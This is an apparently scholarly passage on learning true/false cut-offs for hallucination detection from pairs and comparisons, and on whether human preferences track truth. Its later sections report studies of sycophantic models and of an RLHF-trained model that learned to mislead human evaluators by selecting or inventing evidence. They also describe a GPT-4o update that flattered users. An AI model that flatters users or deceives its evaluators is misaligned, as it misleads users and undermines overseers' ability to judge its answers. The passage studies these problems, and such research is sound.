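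The natural way of collecting pairs already gives the opponent much of this. Two answers to the same question, "1911" and "1921", form a pair that fits both worlds. The pair rules out a third world in which she won in 1913, but it cannot decide between 1911 and 1921. A statement paired with its negation provides no information at all, because exactly one of the two is true in every world.

Correct examples are always enough when every candidate contains exactly one of each statement and its negation. No candidate can then be contained in another, so Angluin's condition holds. The stream must eventually include "she did not win it in 1921", which gives the same information as a "false" label on "she won it in 1921". A real collection of text, however, is unlikely to contain every true denial. With unordered pairs, no list containing two such candidates is detectable, because the opponent can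 pair every statement with its own negation. Both results follow from the theorems above.

All these failures occur because the opponent chooses which truth to pair with which falsehood. Suppose instead that every possible pair of a truth and a falsehood eventually appears. If she won it in 1911, the pair "she was born in Warsaw" and "she won it in 1921" must appear. Both statements would be true if she had won it in 1921, so the pair rules out that date.

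The same thing happens on every list. A candidate that fits all these pairs must give each falsehood the opposite verdict to each truth, so it must be either K or K's exact opposite, with every verdict reversed. A single true/false label on any statement rules out the opposite. The learner can then identify K by naming the lowest-numbered candidate that fits the label and every pair so far, and a detector can use its answer. The learner does not need Angluin's condition, and on a list without exact opposites it does not need the label either. This result is also a deduction, based on an observation by Xiaoyu Li and colleagues about which candidates fit the same pairs.

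Randomly drawn pairs meet the requirement with probability 1, provided every possible pair has some chance of appearing. It is an open question how many pairs a learner would need. The paper suggests there may be a critical density of pairs below which identification fails.

For a finite collection, the number of labels needed to determine every verdict depends on how the pairs connect. If exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of b and c, then a and c are both true or both false. The pairs in a connected group therefore leave only two possible sets of verdicts, each the reverse of the other, and one label settles which is correct. One label is enough for a thousand pairs that link 1,001 statements in a chain, but a thousand pairs with no statement in common may need a thousand labels. Pairs of answers to the same question tend to have no statement in common with other pairs. A few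 pairs that combine statements from different questions ("exactly one of these is true: she was born in Warsaw, she won it in 1921") could remove the need for many labels, although someone would have to know both facts to vouch for them.

### When some of the pairs are wrong

So far, every pair has contained one true statement and one false one. If the opponent may also show a few wrong pairs, in which both statements are true or both are false, unordered pairs can do better than correct examples.

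In the earlier example, where all positive integers except one are true, a learner can identify K from correct examples. If the examples can include even one false statement, no learner can identify K, because the stream 1, 2, 3, ... contains exactly one error whichever number is false.

But every correct pair must contain the false number. After {1, 3}, that number is 1 or 3, so 2 and 4 are certain to be true and a model could already output either. After {2, 3}, the false number can only be 3. A detector then checks whether the model can output 3, and its verdict is final either way if both pairs were correct.

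If some pairs may be wrong, the learner counts, for each number, the pairs that do not contain it, and names the number with the lowest count as the false one. In the stream {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4}, {3, 5}, {3, 6}, for example, 3 is false and {1, 4} is a wrong pair. The number 3 is missing from one pair, 1 and 4 are each missing from four, and 2, 5 and 6 are each missing from five. As the stream continues, the count for 3 grows only when another wrong pair appears, while all other counts grow without limit. The rule therefore works for any finite number of wrong pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are.

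The amount of error other lists can tolerate depends on how many statements lack a shared partner. In general, tolerating k wrong pairs requires that any two candidates, neither of which contains the other, together cover every statement and share at least 2k + 1 statements.

An example with k = 1 shows where the 2 comes from. Let B be the even numbers, and let A be the odd numbers together with 2 and 4. The two candidates together contain every statement, and they share 2 and 4. The opponent shows {1, 2}, which is wrong if A is real, and {4, 6}, which is wrong if B is real. The rest of the stream is {3, 6}, {5, 8}, {7, 10} and so on, which fits both. Exactly one pair is wrong under each candidate, so the learner cannot tell which pair is actually wrong.

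Adding 6 to A gives the candidates three shared statements, 2, 4 and 6. The learner can name A until two pairs contradict it, and B from then on. If A is real, at most one pair ever contradicts it. If B is real, each correct pair that shows 2, 4 or 6 also shows an odd number, and this contradicts A because A contains both. One wrong pair could show two of the three numbers together, but that pair contradicts A as well. In every case, at least two pairs eventually contradict A. In general, an opponent allowed k wrong pairs can choose pairs for the shared statements so that k are wrong if A is real and the other k are wrong if B is real. It can therefore handle 2k shared statements but not 2k + 1.

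Tell-tale sets need the same margin. Each candidate must have a finite tell-tale set, and every smaller candidate contained in that candidate must lack at least 2k + 1 of the set's members. The two requirements are then exact for whole lists. Anthropic's model Claude helped draft the proofs of this part. Xiaoyu Li and colleagues report checking all of them and testing the results by brute force on small sets.

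The threshold applies to detectors too, again by deduction. The learner in the reduction now discards a candidate only when more than k pairs contradict it. A smaller candidate inside K might not be discarded if it lacked 2k or fewer true statements, but then the opponent could show a single stream that is legitimate for both. A model that outputs exactly K would hallucinate if the smaller candidate were correct but not if K were, so no detector could have handled a list containing both.

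The task is harder for a learner that does not know k, the limit on the number of wrong pairs. Let A be the even numbers and B all positive integers except 1. The opponent first pairs even numbers with 1. These pairs are consistent with A, so the learner must at some point name A. The opponent then shows {1, 3}, which is correct if B is real and wrong if A is real, and returns to pairing even numbers with 1 until the learner names A again. It then shows {1, 5}, and so on. A learner that knew the limit would abandon A once more than k pairs were inconsistent with it. Without the limit, the learner can never rule out A, because A with a few more errors is always possible. On a list of two or more candidates, success with an unknown number of errors requires that no statement be false in two of them and that any two share infinitely many true statements. The Curie worlds fail this requirement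 for the same reason they failed before, so the robustness of pairs helps little there.

If the number of wrong pairs is unlimited, no learner is guaranteed to succeed on any list with at least two candidates, however rare the wrong pairs are. Some pair always fits both candidates, and the opponent can repeat it for almost the whole game, inserting the pairs that each candidate needs at longer and longer intervals. This works even if the number of wrong pairs among the first n grows only like log log n, which is about three in the first billion. The proportion of wrong pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much error a learner can withstand. On the list with one false number, the number of different truths shown by the correct pairs matters instead. The counting rule still succeeds if this number eventually always exceeds the number of wrong pairs by more than one, even if both grow forever.

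### Revealing which statement is the true one

Now suppose every pair correctly lists the true statement first. The learner can ignore the second statements and treat the first ones as correct examples. This lets it distinguish the even numbers from the odd numbers, and the two Curie worlds from each other if they are the only candidates.

The false statements may add no information, though. Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, ... and the set of all positive integers, and a statement 0 is false in all of them. The opponent pairs every true number with 0. The learner already knows that 0 is false, so the pairs give it only correct examples, and every detector fails as before.

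The learner need not know the falsehood in advance. Given correct examples, it can pair each one with the lowest-numbered statement that has not yet appeared. Every true statement numbered below the first falsehood eventually appears, and the falsehood never does, so from some step on the partner is always that falsehood. A detector that succeeds on ordered pairs however the opponent chooses the partners also succeeds on these pairs, if it is restarted whenever the partner changes. Ordered pairs therefore make detection possible on exactly the lists where correct examples do. Revealing the order removes the requirement that candidates overlap and cover everything, but Angluin's condition is still required.

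The same argument explains an older theorem by Shinohara, surveyed in *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007). Shinohara gave the learner all the true statements and at least n arbitrary false ones, marked as false, with n fixed beforehand. If every candidate leaves out at least n statements, the learner can identify only what it could already identify from the true statements alone.

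False statements can help more when they are well chosen. In the example with 0, suppose K is {1, ..., 10} and the opponent shows only one pair with a positive number, say 500, in the false position. Only the candidates up to {1, ..., 499} remain, and correct examples are enough to identify any member of a finite list. Baliga, Case and Jain, whose work the survey also covers, let a teacher pick the false examples. Two were enough for a learner to identify any set whose members a computer program can list. However, this result depends partly on the teacher being able to use the number of the false statement as a code for the answer, so that the learner reads off K instead of inferring it. Baliga, Case and Jain prevented this by allowing other false statements to be mixed in with the chosen ones. A finite set of chosen false statements for each K then made the same collections learnable as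 full labels do, and each increase in the permitted size of that set made more collections learnable.

If the opponent has to include every false statement as well as every true one, ordered pairs are a fully labelled stream delivered two statements at a time, so detection is possible on every list. Both the ordering and the full coverage matter. For example, the unordered stream {1, 2}, {3, 4}, ... includes every statement, but it is the same whether the true statements are the even numbers or the odd ones.

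To judge a single model, the pairs do not need to cover every false statement. The detector that waits for complaints succeeds if each false statement the model can output eventually appears as the false statement in a pair. For example, if the correct date is 1911 and the model might answer 1921, a pair of those two dates helps, but a pair of 1911 and 1850, which the model would never output, does not.

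## Can a detector get a true/false cut-off from comparisons?

The ordered pairs at the end of the last section each contained one true and one false statement, but in a real comparison both may be true or both false. Assume for now that people compare statements only on truth and rank a false statement above a true one only by accident. Whether they really judge this way is a separate question. Even under this assumption, a detector that learns which statement in a pair is better must still work out which statements are false.

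### Scores that fit every comparison

The usual way to learn from comparisons is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer to a prompt a score r, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. A higher score means an answer is more likely to be true, so the detector flags answers that score below the cut-off. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice, which is 0.13 for a probability of 0.88 and 2.13 for 0.12.

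Comparisons between answers to the same prompt rank the answers but don't show whether even the best one is true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt changes none of the preference probabilities. For example, if two answers score 3 and 1, the chance of preferring the first is 0.88. Subtracting 4 from both scores gives −1 and −3, which leaves that chance and the loss unchanged, but a cut-off at 0 now rejects both answers instead of passing both. The margin between two answers doesn't show whether the better one is true either, because a correct answer of "1911" may beat "1921" by the same margin as "1921" beats "1931".

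The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, which also distorts the ranking across prompts. Suppose the true and false answers score 3 and 1 on one prompt, and −1 and −3 on another. Each pair is in the right order, but the false answer that scores 1 ranks above the true answer that scores −1, so the AUROC over all four answers is 0.75. With 100 such prompts and the least favourable constants, the AUROC falls to 0.505, barely better than guessing, even though the true answer still outscores the false one on every prompt.

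Comparisons across prompts would help. For example, people could also judge whether a statement about Curie is more likely to be true than one about Frederick Soddy. If enough such judgements linked all the prompts, only one unknown constant would remain for the whole collection, so the detector would need only one cut-off.

### Two heaps with known shares of true statements

*Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons* (Feng, Shu and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find a true/false cut-off from comparisons without labelling individual statements. The method requires randomly drawn pairs and a known share of true statements (the base rate).

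To form a pair, someone draws two statements independently from the population. An annotator knows whether each is true but reveals only whether the first can count as the better one. The pair is acceptable unless the first statement is false and the second true. With a base rate of 70 per cent, 1,000 draws give on average:

| First statement | Second statement | Pairs drawn | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
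| True | True | 490 | 490 |
| True | False | 210 | 210 |
| False | True | 210 | 0 |
| False | False | 90 | 90 |

The 790 kept pairs can be split into two groups: the first statements, which were preferred, and the second statements. The preferred group contains 700 true and 90 false statements, so 88.6 per cent of it is true. The second group contains 490 true and 300 false statements, so 62.0 per cent is true. Nobody has labelled which statements are false, but the base rate determines both percentages.

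These percentages are enough to separate the two kinds of error. Thirty per cent of the second heap is 147 true and 90 false statements, and subtracting these from the preferred heap leaves 553 true statements and no false ones. Seventy per cent of the preferred heap is 490 true and 63 false statements, and subtracting these from the second heap leaves 237 false statements and no true ones. The subtraction uses only counts, so it doesn't require knowing which statements cancel.

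A detector that flags 10 per cent of true statements and 80 per cent of false ones has a real error rate, or risk, of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13. It flags 142 statements and passes 648 in the preferred heap, and flags 289 and passes 501 in the other. The false alarms come to 142 − 0.3 × 289 = 55.3, and the missed hallucinations to 501 − 0.7 × 648 = 47.4. Dividing their sum, 102.7, by the 790 statements in each heap gives 0.13, the correct risk.

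In general, let π be the base rate, F₁ and F₂ the shares of the preferred and the other heap that the detector flags, and P₁ and P₂ the shares it passes. Then:

risk = [F₁ − (1 − π)F₂] + [P₂ − πP₁]

The first bracket is the share of all statements that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are missed hallucinations. For a detector that calls every statement true, F₁ and F₂ are 0 and P₁ and P₂ are 1, so the formula gives 1 − π, or 0.3. This is correct because the detector misses every false statement, and 30 per cent of the statements are false.

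To train a detector, Feng and colleagues replace the counts with a smooth loss and look for the weights that minimize the result. With real samples, a flexible network can make a bracket negative by fitting noise in the data, even though an error rate cannot be negative. They therefore also tried replacing negative brackets with zero or with their absolute value.

### What happens if the base rate is wrong

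The formula includes the base rate, π, so an error in π directly affects the estimated risk and moves the cut-off. The table applies the formula to the same pairs using three assumed base rates, when the real one is 70 per cent. The last column shows where training would put the cut-off if the detector could calculate each statement's chance of being true.

| Assumed base rate | Estimated risk, everything called true | Estimated risk, detector above | Estimated risk, perfect detector | Flags statements whose chance of being true is below |
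|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 32% |

If the assumed base rate of true statements is too low, the detector flags too many statements, and if it is too high, the detector misses hallucinations. Labeling every statement true can't test the assumption, because the formula then returns one minus the assumed base rate regardless of the actual rate.

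A cruder method doesn't need the base rate. It labels the preferred statement in each pair true and the other false, then trains on those labels. This minimises the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, which puts the cut-off in the same place as assuming that half the statements are true. Comparisons of random pairs are therefore enough to set a cut-off, but it minimises the total number of errors only if that assumption is correct. Feng and colleagues' results on USPS, a set of handwritten digits that they divided into two classes, fit this. When the classes were equally common, the crude method was right on 91.3 per cent of examples and the formula on 91.1 per cent. When 80 per cent of examples were in the positive class, which stands for "true" here, the crude method was right on 73.1 per cent and the formula on 89.9 per cent.

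The share of pairs that annotators discard also helps to estimate the base rate, π. If they keep 79 per cent of the pairs, then π(1 − π) is 0.21, and the base rate is either 30 or 70 per cent. Feng and colleagues point out that choosing between the two requires knowing only whether most statements are true. The estimate is sensitive to small errors near 50 per cent. Keeping 75 per cent of pairs implies a base rate of 50 per cent, while keeping 76 per cent implies 40 or 60.

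### The pairs people naturally compare

An annotator who sees a false statement followed by a true one would normally swap them instead of discarding the pair. All 1,000 pairs then remain, and 91 per cent of the preferred statements and 49 per cent of the others are true. The formula above no longer fits, and it returns −0.017 for the detector whose real risk is 0.13.

This is easy to repair, because the subtraction works for any two heaps whose shares of true statements are known and different. Lu and colleagues published the general formula in 2019, and *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) also gives it. With shares of 91 and 49 per cent, it returns the correct 0.13. But the user has to know how the pairs came about.

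Comparing answers to the same question causes more trouble, because the statements in a pair are not independent. Easy questions tend to produce two true answers and hard ones two false answers. If the base rate is still 70 per cent, but pairs with one true and one false answer are only half as common as they would be by chance, a perfect detector would seem to err on 23 per cent of statements. The usual way of collecting preferences, which shows annotators several answers to one prompt side by side, therefore breaks the independence assumption needed to recover the cut-off. Pairing answers from different questions at random restores independence, but the annotator then has to compare unrelated claims, such as one about the chemistry prize and one about contract law.

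The method also assumes that annotators order two true statements, or two false ones, at random. If they instead put the more detailed of two true statements first, the true statements in the two heaps will differ in detail and no longer cancel.

When all the assumptions hold, Feng and colleagues' error bound limits how much worse the trained detector can be than the best detector of the same type. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

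4ρ(1 + π)C₁ + 4ρ(2 − π)C₂ + 6M√(ln(8/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of pairs, M is the largest possible loss, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the score. C₁ and C₂ measure how easily detectors of this type could fit random labels on each heap. For common neural networks they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as the last term does, so halving the bound takes four times as many pairs. With 10,000 pairs, δ = 0.05 and M = 1, the last term alone is 0.096. Unlike the results about success in the limit, this bound holds for a finite number of pairs, but it only compares the trained detector with the best available one. If the best one has a high error rate, the trained one will too.

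Feng and colleagues tested the method on standard datasets, mostly images of digits, characters and clothes. They treated the base rate as known and generated the two sets artificially instead of asking people to make comparisons.

### Same or different

An annotator might instead say only whether two statements have the same truth value. The pairs with different truth values are like the unordered pairs of the last section, except that they are drawn at random instead of chosen by an opponent.

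At a base rate of 70 per cent, 1,000 random pairs include 490 in which both statements are true and 90 in which both are false, so 84.5 per cent of the statements in "same" pairs are true, compared with exactly half in "different" pairs. This again gives two sets with known shares of true statements. "Different" pairs and a set of unlabelled statements also suffice, because the shares are then 50 and 70 per cent. Chiang and Sugiyama give the formulas for these cases, which all require a base rate other than 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, half the statements in each set are true, and swapping true and false throughout would produce the same data.

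With finite samples, the estimates become noisy well before that point. The formulas divide by the difference between the shares of true and false statements in the population, which is 0.4 at a base rate of 70 per cent and 0.02 at 51 per cent. Sampling noise is therefore about 20 times as large at 51 per cent as at 70 per cent, and matching the precision at 70 per cent takes roughly 400 times as many pairs. Ordered comparisons avoid this problem because the two heaps still differ at a base rate of 50 per cent, where two-thirds of the preferred heap and one-third of the other are true.

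*Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) collects both a comparison and a same/different label for every pair and combines them in one training objective. The method still needs a known base rate other than 50 per cent. In tests with 70 per cent positive examples, it beat comparisons alone on all eight data sets and same/different labels alone on six. On MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, it reached 90.2 per cent accuracy, against 70.6 for comparisons alone, 83.9 for same/different labels alone and 99.0 for full labels.

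Comparisons may have done so badly partly because Tate and colleagues keep every pair but use Feng and colleagues' formula, which assumes that annotators discard some. Tate and colleagues also derived both parts of the combined labels from the true classes, so if a pair is marked "different" and put in order, its first member must be positive and its second negative. At a base rate of 70 per cent, 42 per cent of the pairs are therefore equivalent to two ordinary labels each. Their tables do not include the obvious baseline of ordinary training on those pairs alone, weighted by the base rate.

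Their combined objective also does not estimate the error rate, because it combines such an estimate with a reward for putting pairs in the right order. A perfect detector scores −1 on it. If 70 per cent of statements are true, the reward raises the best cut-off, below which the detector flags a statement, from a 50 per cent chance of being true to 64 per cent. The cut-off can greatly affect accuracy. On one data set, PMU-UD, two versions of the method both had an AUROC of 0.992, but one was 84.5 per cent accurate and the other 97.1 per cent. They ranked the examples equally well, so most of the difference must come from where the cut-off fell.

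### Giving the scores a zero

When people compare only answers to the same prompt, the scores need an anchor, some extra judgement that fixes what zero means.

One option is to let annotators reject every answer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) treats "reject all" as one more item on the list, with its score fixed at 0. In the example above, annotators now reject both answers 4 per cent of the time when the answers score 3 and 1, and 71 per cent of the time when they score −1 and −3. Among annotators who choose an answer, 88 per cent choose the first in both cases, so the rejections distinguish the two cases but comparisons alone could not.

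In Rho and Lee's model, a score above 0 means that an answer is acceptable for that prompt, and they expect people to be stricter about answers to factual questions than to creative ones. A score of 0 would separate true answers from false ones only if annotators rejected answers solely for being false. But an annotator who follows that rule labels both answers "false" by rejecting both, and labels an answer "true" by choosing it. The cut-off at 0 therefore comes from true/false labels collected during the comparison. Compared with labelling every answer, the annotator only avoids having to judge the losing answer when the winner is true.

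The proportion of rejections in the training data matters as much as the base rate discussed earlier. If people reject both answers 10 per cent of the time and a developer rebalances the data so that rejections make up a third, Rho and Lee's formula implies that every score falls by about 1.5, so an answer that should score 1 would fail. Developers lose the anchor altogether if they discard the rejections. HelpSteer2-Preference, a public collection of comparisons, let annotators mark both answers as invalid, but its creators removed those cases before training.

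Even if zero is the correct cut-off for single answers, it becomes too low when a system generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, because the winner's score is often too high by chance. Rho and Lee tested this on 1,000 prompts from film reviews, where "acceptable" meant positive in tone and a sentiment classifier with added noise replaced the human annotator. Their model wrongly accepted 104 answers when it generated one per prompt, and 210 when it kept the best of 32. Generating the answers in two batches of 16 and raising the cut-off reduced this to 63. The same could happen to a factuality detector that also picks the answers it judges, though these experiments did not involve facts.

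Ties are less useful for setting a cut-off. Two answers can be judged equally good because both are true or because both are false, and adding a constant to both scores leaves them tied. Ties help only by sorting pairs into "same" and "different", and getting a cut-off from those groups again requires random pairs and a base rate.

Comparing an answer with a statement already known to be true or false can settle whether the answer is true, but only for some outcomes. If annotators never rank a false statement above a true one, an answer that beats a known truth must be true, and an answer that loses to a known falsehood must be false. An answer that loses to a known truth or beats a known falsehood could be either. If annotators order two true statements at random, a true answer loses to seven known truths in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, so seven straight losses are strong evidence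 that an answer is false. This calculation fails if a true answer keeps losing for the same reason, such as clumsy wording.

The most direct way to set the cut-off is with a few true/false labels. If comparisons across prompts have put all the scores on one scale, the developer has to locate only one cut-off, and the number of labels needed depends on the error rate the developer wants to guarantee. If each prompt's scores are shifted by a different unknown constant, labels on some prompts do not determine the constants for the others.

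### Few tests on factual claims

Experiments that train a factuality detector on comparisons seem to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. One of the closest is *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which is about reward models, networks trained on comparisons to score answers. It uses a fixed rule to choose the better of two responses. When the retrieved documents contain the answer, the rule compares the responses first on whether they attempt an answer, then on whether the documents support it, then on correctness and finally on completeness, and the first difference decides the winner. When the documents don't contain the answer, the response that declines to answer wins. Applied to 100 questions with six variants of the retrieved documents, the rule produced 3,600 comparisons, of which 2,380 were ties and were discarded.

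This rule requires a verdict on each response before any are compared, so the comparisons save no labelling. Converting the verdicts into preferences also discards the information needed to set a cut-off. For example, a fully correct response preferred to an incomplete one and an unsupported response preferred to a refusal are both recorded as winners.

Other work uses pairs to supplement labels. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) first trains a network on pairs built from labelled statements and their paraphrases, then adds a small classifier that decides whether a source supports a statement. With 1 per cent of the labels, the method outperformed detectors trained on full data sets. Because the pairs depend on existing labels, this result does not show that unlabelled comparisons could replace the other 99 per cent.

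Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, builds pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single word or number, but trains detectors on the individual statements with their labels. The pairs make true and false statements almost equally common, which simplifies training, but a cut-off chosen for an even split will flag too many statements as false when 70 per cent are true. Feng and colleagues' formula can correct for the base rate, but apparently nobody has yet tried it on statements written by a language model.

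## Do people prefer the true answer?

The methods for finding a cut-off from comparisons assume that people rank a false statement above a true one only by accident. But people also choose answers for their prose, length or list of references, so scores trained on these choices reflect those qualities as well as truth. If people regularly prefer polished or flattering false answers to true ones, collecting more comparisons only increases confidence in the wrong ranking.

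### How often the preferred answer is the more accurate one

Testing whether people prefer the true answer requires both their preference between two answers and a separate judgment of which is more accurate. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Annotators who could see the relevant context compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 pairs (72 per cent), they preferred the answer that a language model had scored as more correct. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 82 per cent, and the model's scores may also be wrong.

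Whether people prefer the true answer depends heavily on what it is compared with. An answer that says Curie won the chemistry prize "at some point in her career" is true but of little use to someone who wants the year. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 people each chose five times between a false answer and a true but uninformative one, and they chose the false answer 273 times out of 400, or 68 per cent. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because more than 70 per cent gave the right verdict when they had to check particular sentences from the version they preferred, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

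Larger collections suggest that people prefer truthful answers, but only slightly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. Truthfulness and matching the user's beliefs both raised that chance, but no feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. GPT-4's mistakes about which answer was more truthful would make the effect of truthfulness look smaller than it is.

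In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd-workers marked errors in 900 texts and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

### Length, references and confidence

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes from a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search. When they added features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model, they found that an answer one unit longer on their normalised scale, and otherwise equal, would win 58 per cent of the time. This fell to 54 per cent when users only wanted to look up a fact.

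For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so one more unit of either was associated with a rise in an answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 57 per cent. Answers with more references may also be better in other ways, but if users had opened the cited pages, the two coefficients should have been further apart.

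*OmniScientist* (2025) reports that citation count was almost decisive in votes on literature reviews when one answer had clearly more citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), however, people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer citations, from more varied sources. They also tended to reject answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can see such a mismatch on the page, but they have to open a source to check whether it supports a claim. People may therefore penalise errors that are easy to check and miss the others.

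Tone can even reverse people's judgements about which texts contain more errors. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowd-workers who marked errors. The crowd-workers generally missed factual errors that the researchers found in their own careful annotations, and missed more of them in assertive texts. They marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowd-workers reported. Fluency could not explain much either, because fewer than 1 per cent of the texts in the first experiment had grammar or spelling mistakes.

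### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters the user when it should not. To see whether people reward this, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared answers that corrected the user with convincing answers that agreed. A preference model trained partly on human comparisons and used in building Claude 2 ranked the agreeing answer above a plain correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually ranked higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still ranked higher in 45 per cent of cases. This was a severe test, because the team had selected each false answer from 4,096 attempts as the one a preference model scored highest. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions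 got harder.

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took into account whether the user's claim was valid. They graded 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF, the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from five countries. The table shows the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

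| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On factual claims, people favoured agreement with the user more when the user was right, as they would if they preferred the truth. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. The same kind of feedback can therefore carry different information depending on who gives it and what the site asks of them. The language model that did the grading matched the majority of three human graders on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

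Two experiments with live assistants suggest that people prefer agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. This suggests that participants might have favoured a different assistant if asked which was most objective rather than which they wanted to keep talking to.

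In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini given different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for a version told to agree. In a study of 200 people, participants gave the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the version without special instructions 4.41. But they rated conversations about policies such as a four-day week, not the factual questions, and the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. The ratings therefore don't show that anyone preferred a false answer, though a developer who chose between these versions by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate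 one.

### Who notices a falsehood

To prefer the true answer because it is true, people must notice that the other one is false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people notice false answers. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, to check a model's answers to questions about a long passage. Each question had two possible answers. The evaluators had three minutes, could consult the passage, and earned a bonus for being right.

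The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning against a reward model that imitated human judgements, and had people evaluate its answers again. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, while accuracy barely changed. With the reward model built for this task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that they rejected fell from 59 to 35 per cent. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance by selecting or inventing evidence. Both models were small by today's standards, but the experiment shows that training a model on people's approval can reduce the share of falsehoods they notice.

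Knowing the topic should help people judge answers, but their doubt is not a reliable sign of error. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who knew the topic and trusted chatbots were more likely to accept correct answers, though the same trust would presumably lead people to accept more wrong answers too. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot often rejected correct answers.

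A detector that relies on user complaints cannot catch a model whose falsehoods no user notices. Users are more likely to miss falsehoods that are stated assertively, agree with their views, or concern topics they know little about. Adding users helps only if some of them know enough to recognize the falsehoods.

### A plain truth against a polished falsehood

A small calculation shows how this affects a detector. The table gives the chance that an annotator picks the true answer from a pair containing one true and one false answer. An answer gains 1 point if it is polished and loses 2 if the annotator notices that it is false. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in points into a chance of being chosen. The points are invented, but the noticing rates in the last two columns are the ones Wen and colleagues measured before and after training.

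| | Falsehood noticed | Falsehood missed | 59% notice | 35% notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer plain, false one polished | 73% | 27% | 54% | 43% |
| Both equally polished | 88% | 50% | 72% | 63% |
| True answer polished, false one plain | 95% | 73% | 86% | 81% |

When 35 per cent of annotators notice the error, annotators choose the polished false answer over the plain true one 57 per cent of the time. A majority vote among many annotators would almost always pick the false answer, so adding annotators would not average out the mistake.

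The problem is hard to see in the overall figures. If half the pairs are equally polished and the rest split evenly between the other two rows, annotators pick the true answer 63 per cent of the time. But a detector trained on these choices would rank polished true answers first, then polished false ones, then plain true ones, then plain false ones. If the four kinds were equally common, its AUROC would be 0.75, even though any cut-off that passes the plain true answers also passes the polished false ones.

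A developer who can measure polish can subtract its effect, much as Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length. Here, this would again rank the unpolished true answer above the polished false one, because people still prefer the true answer when both are equally polished. It would not help with falsehoods that nobody notices, because people then choose between equally polished answers at random.

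### Thumbs, repeated questions and abandoned chats

Chat services also collect feedback on single answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was trained on such feedback. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

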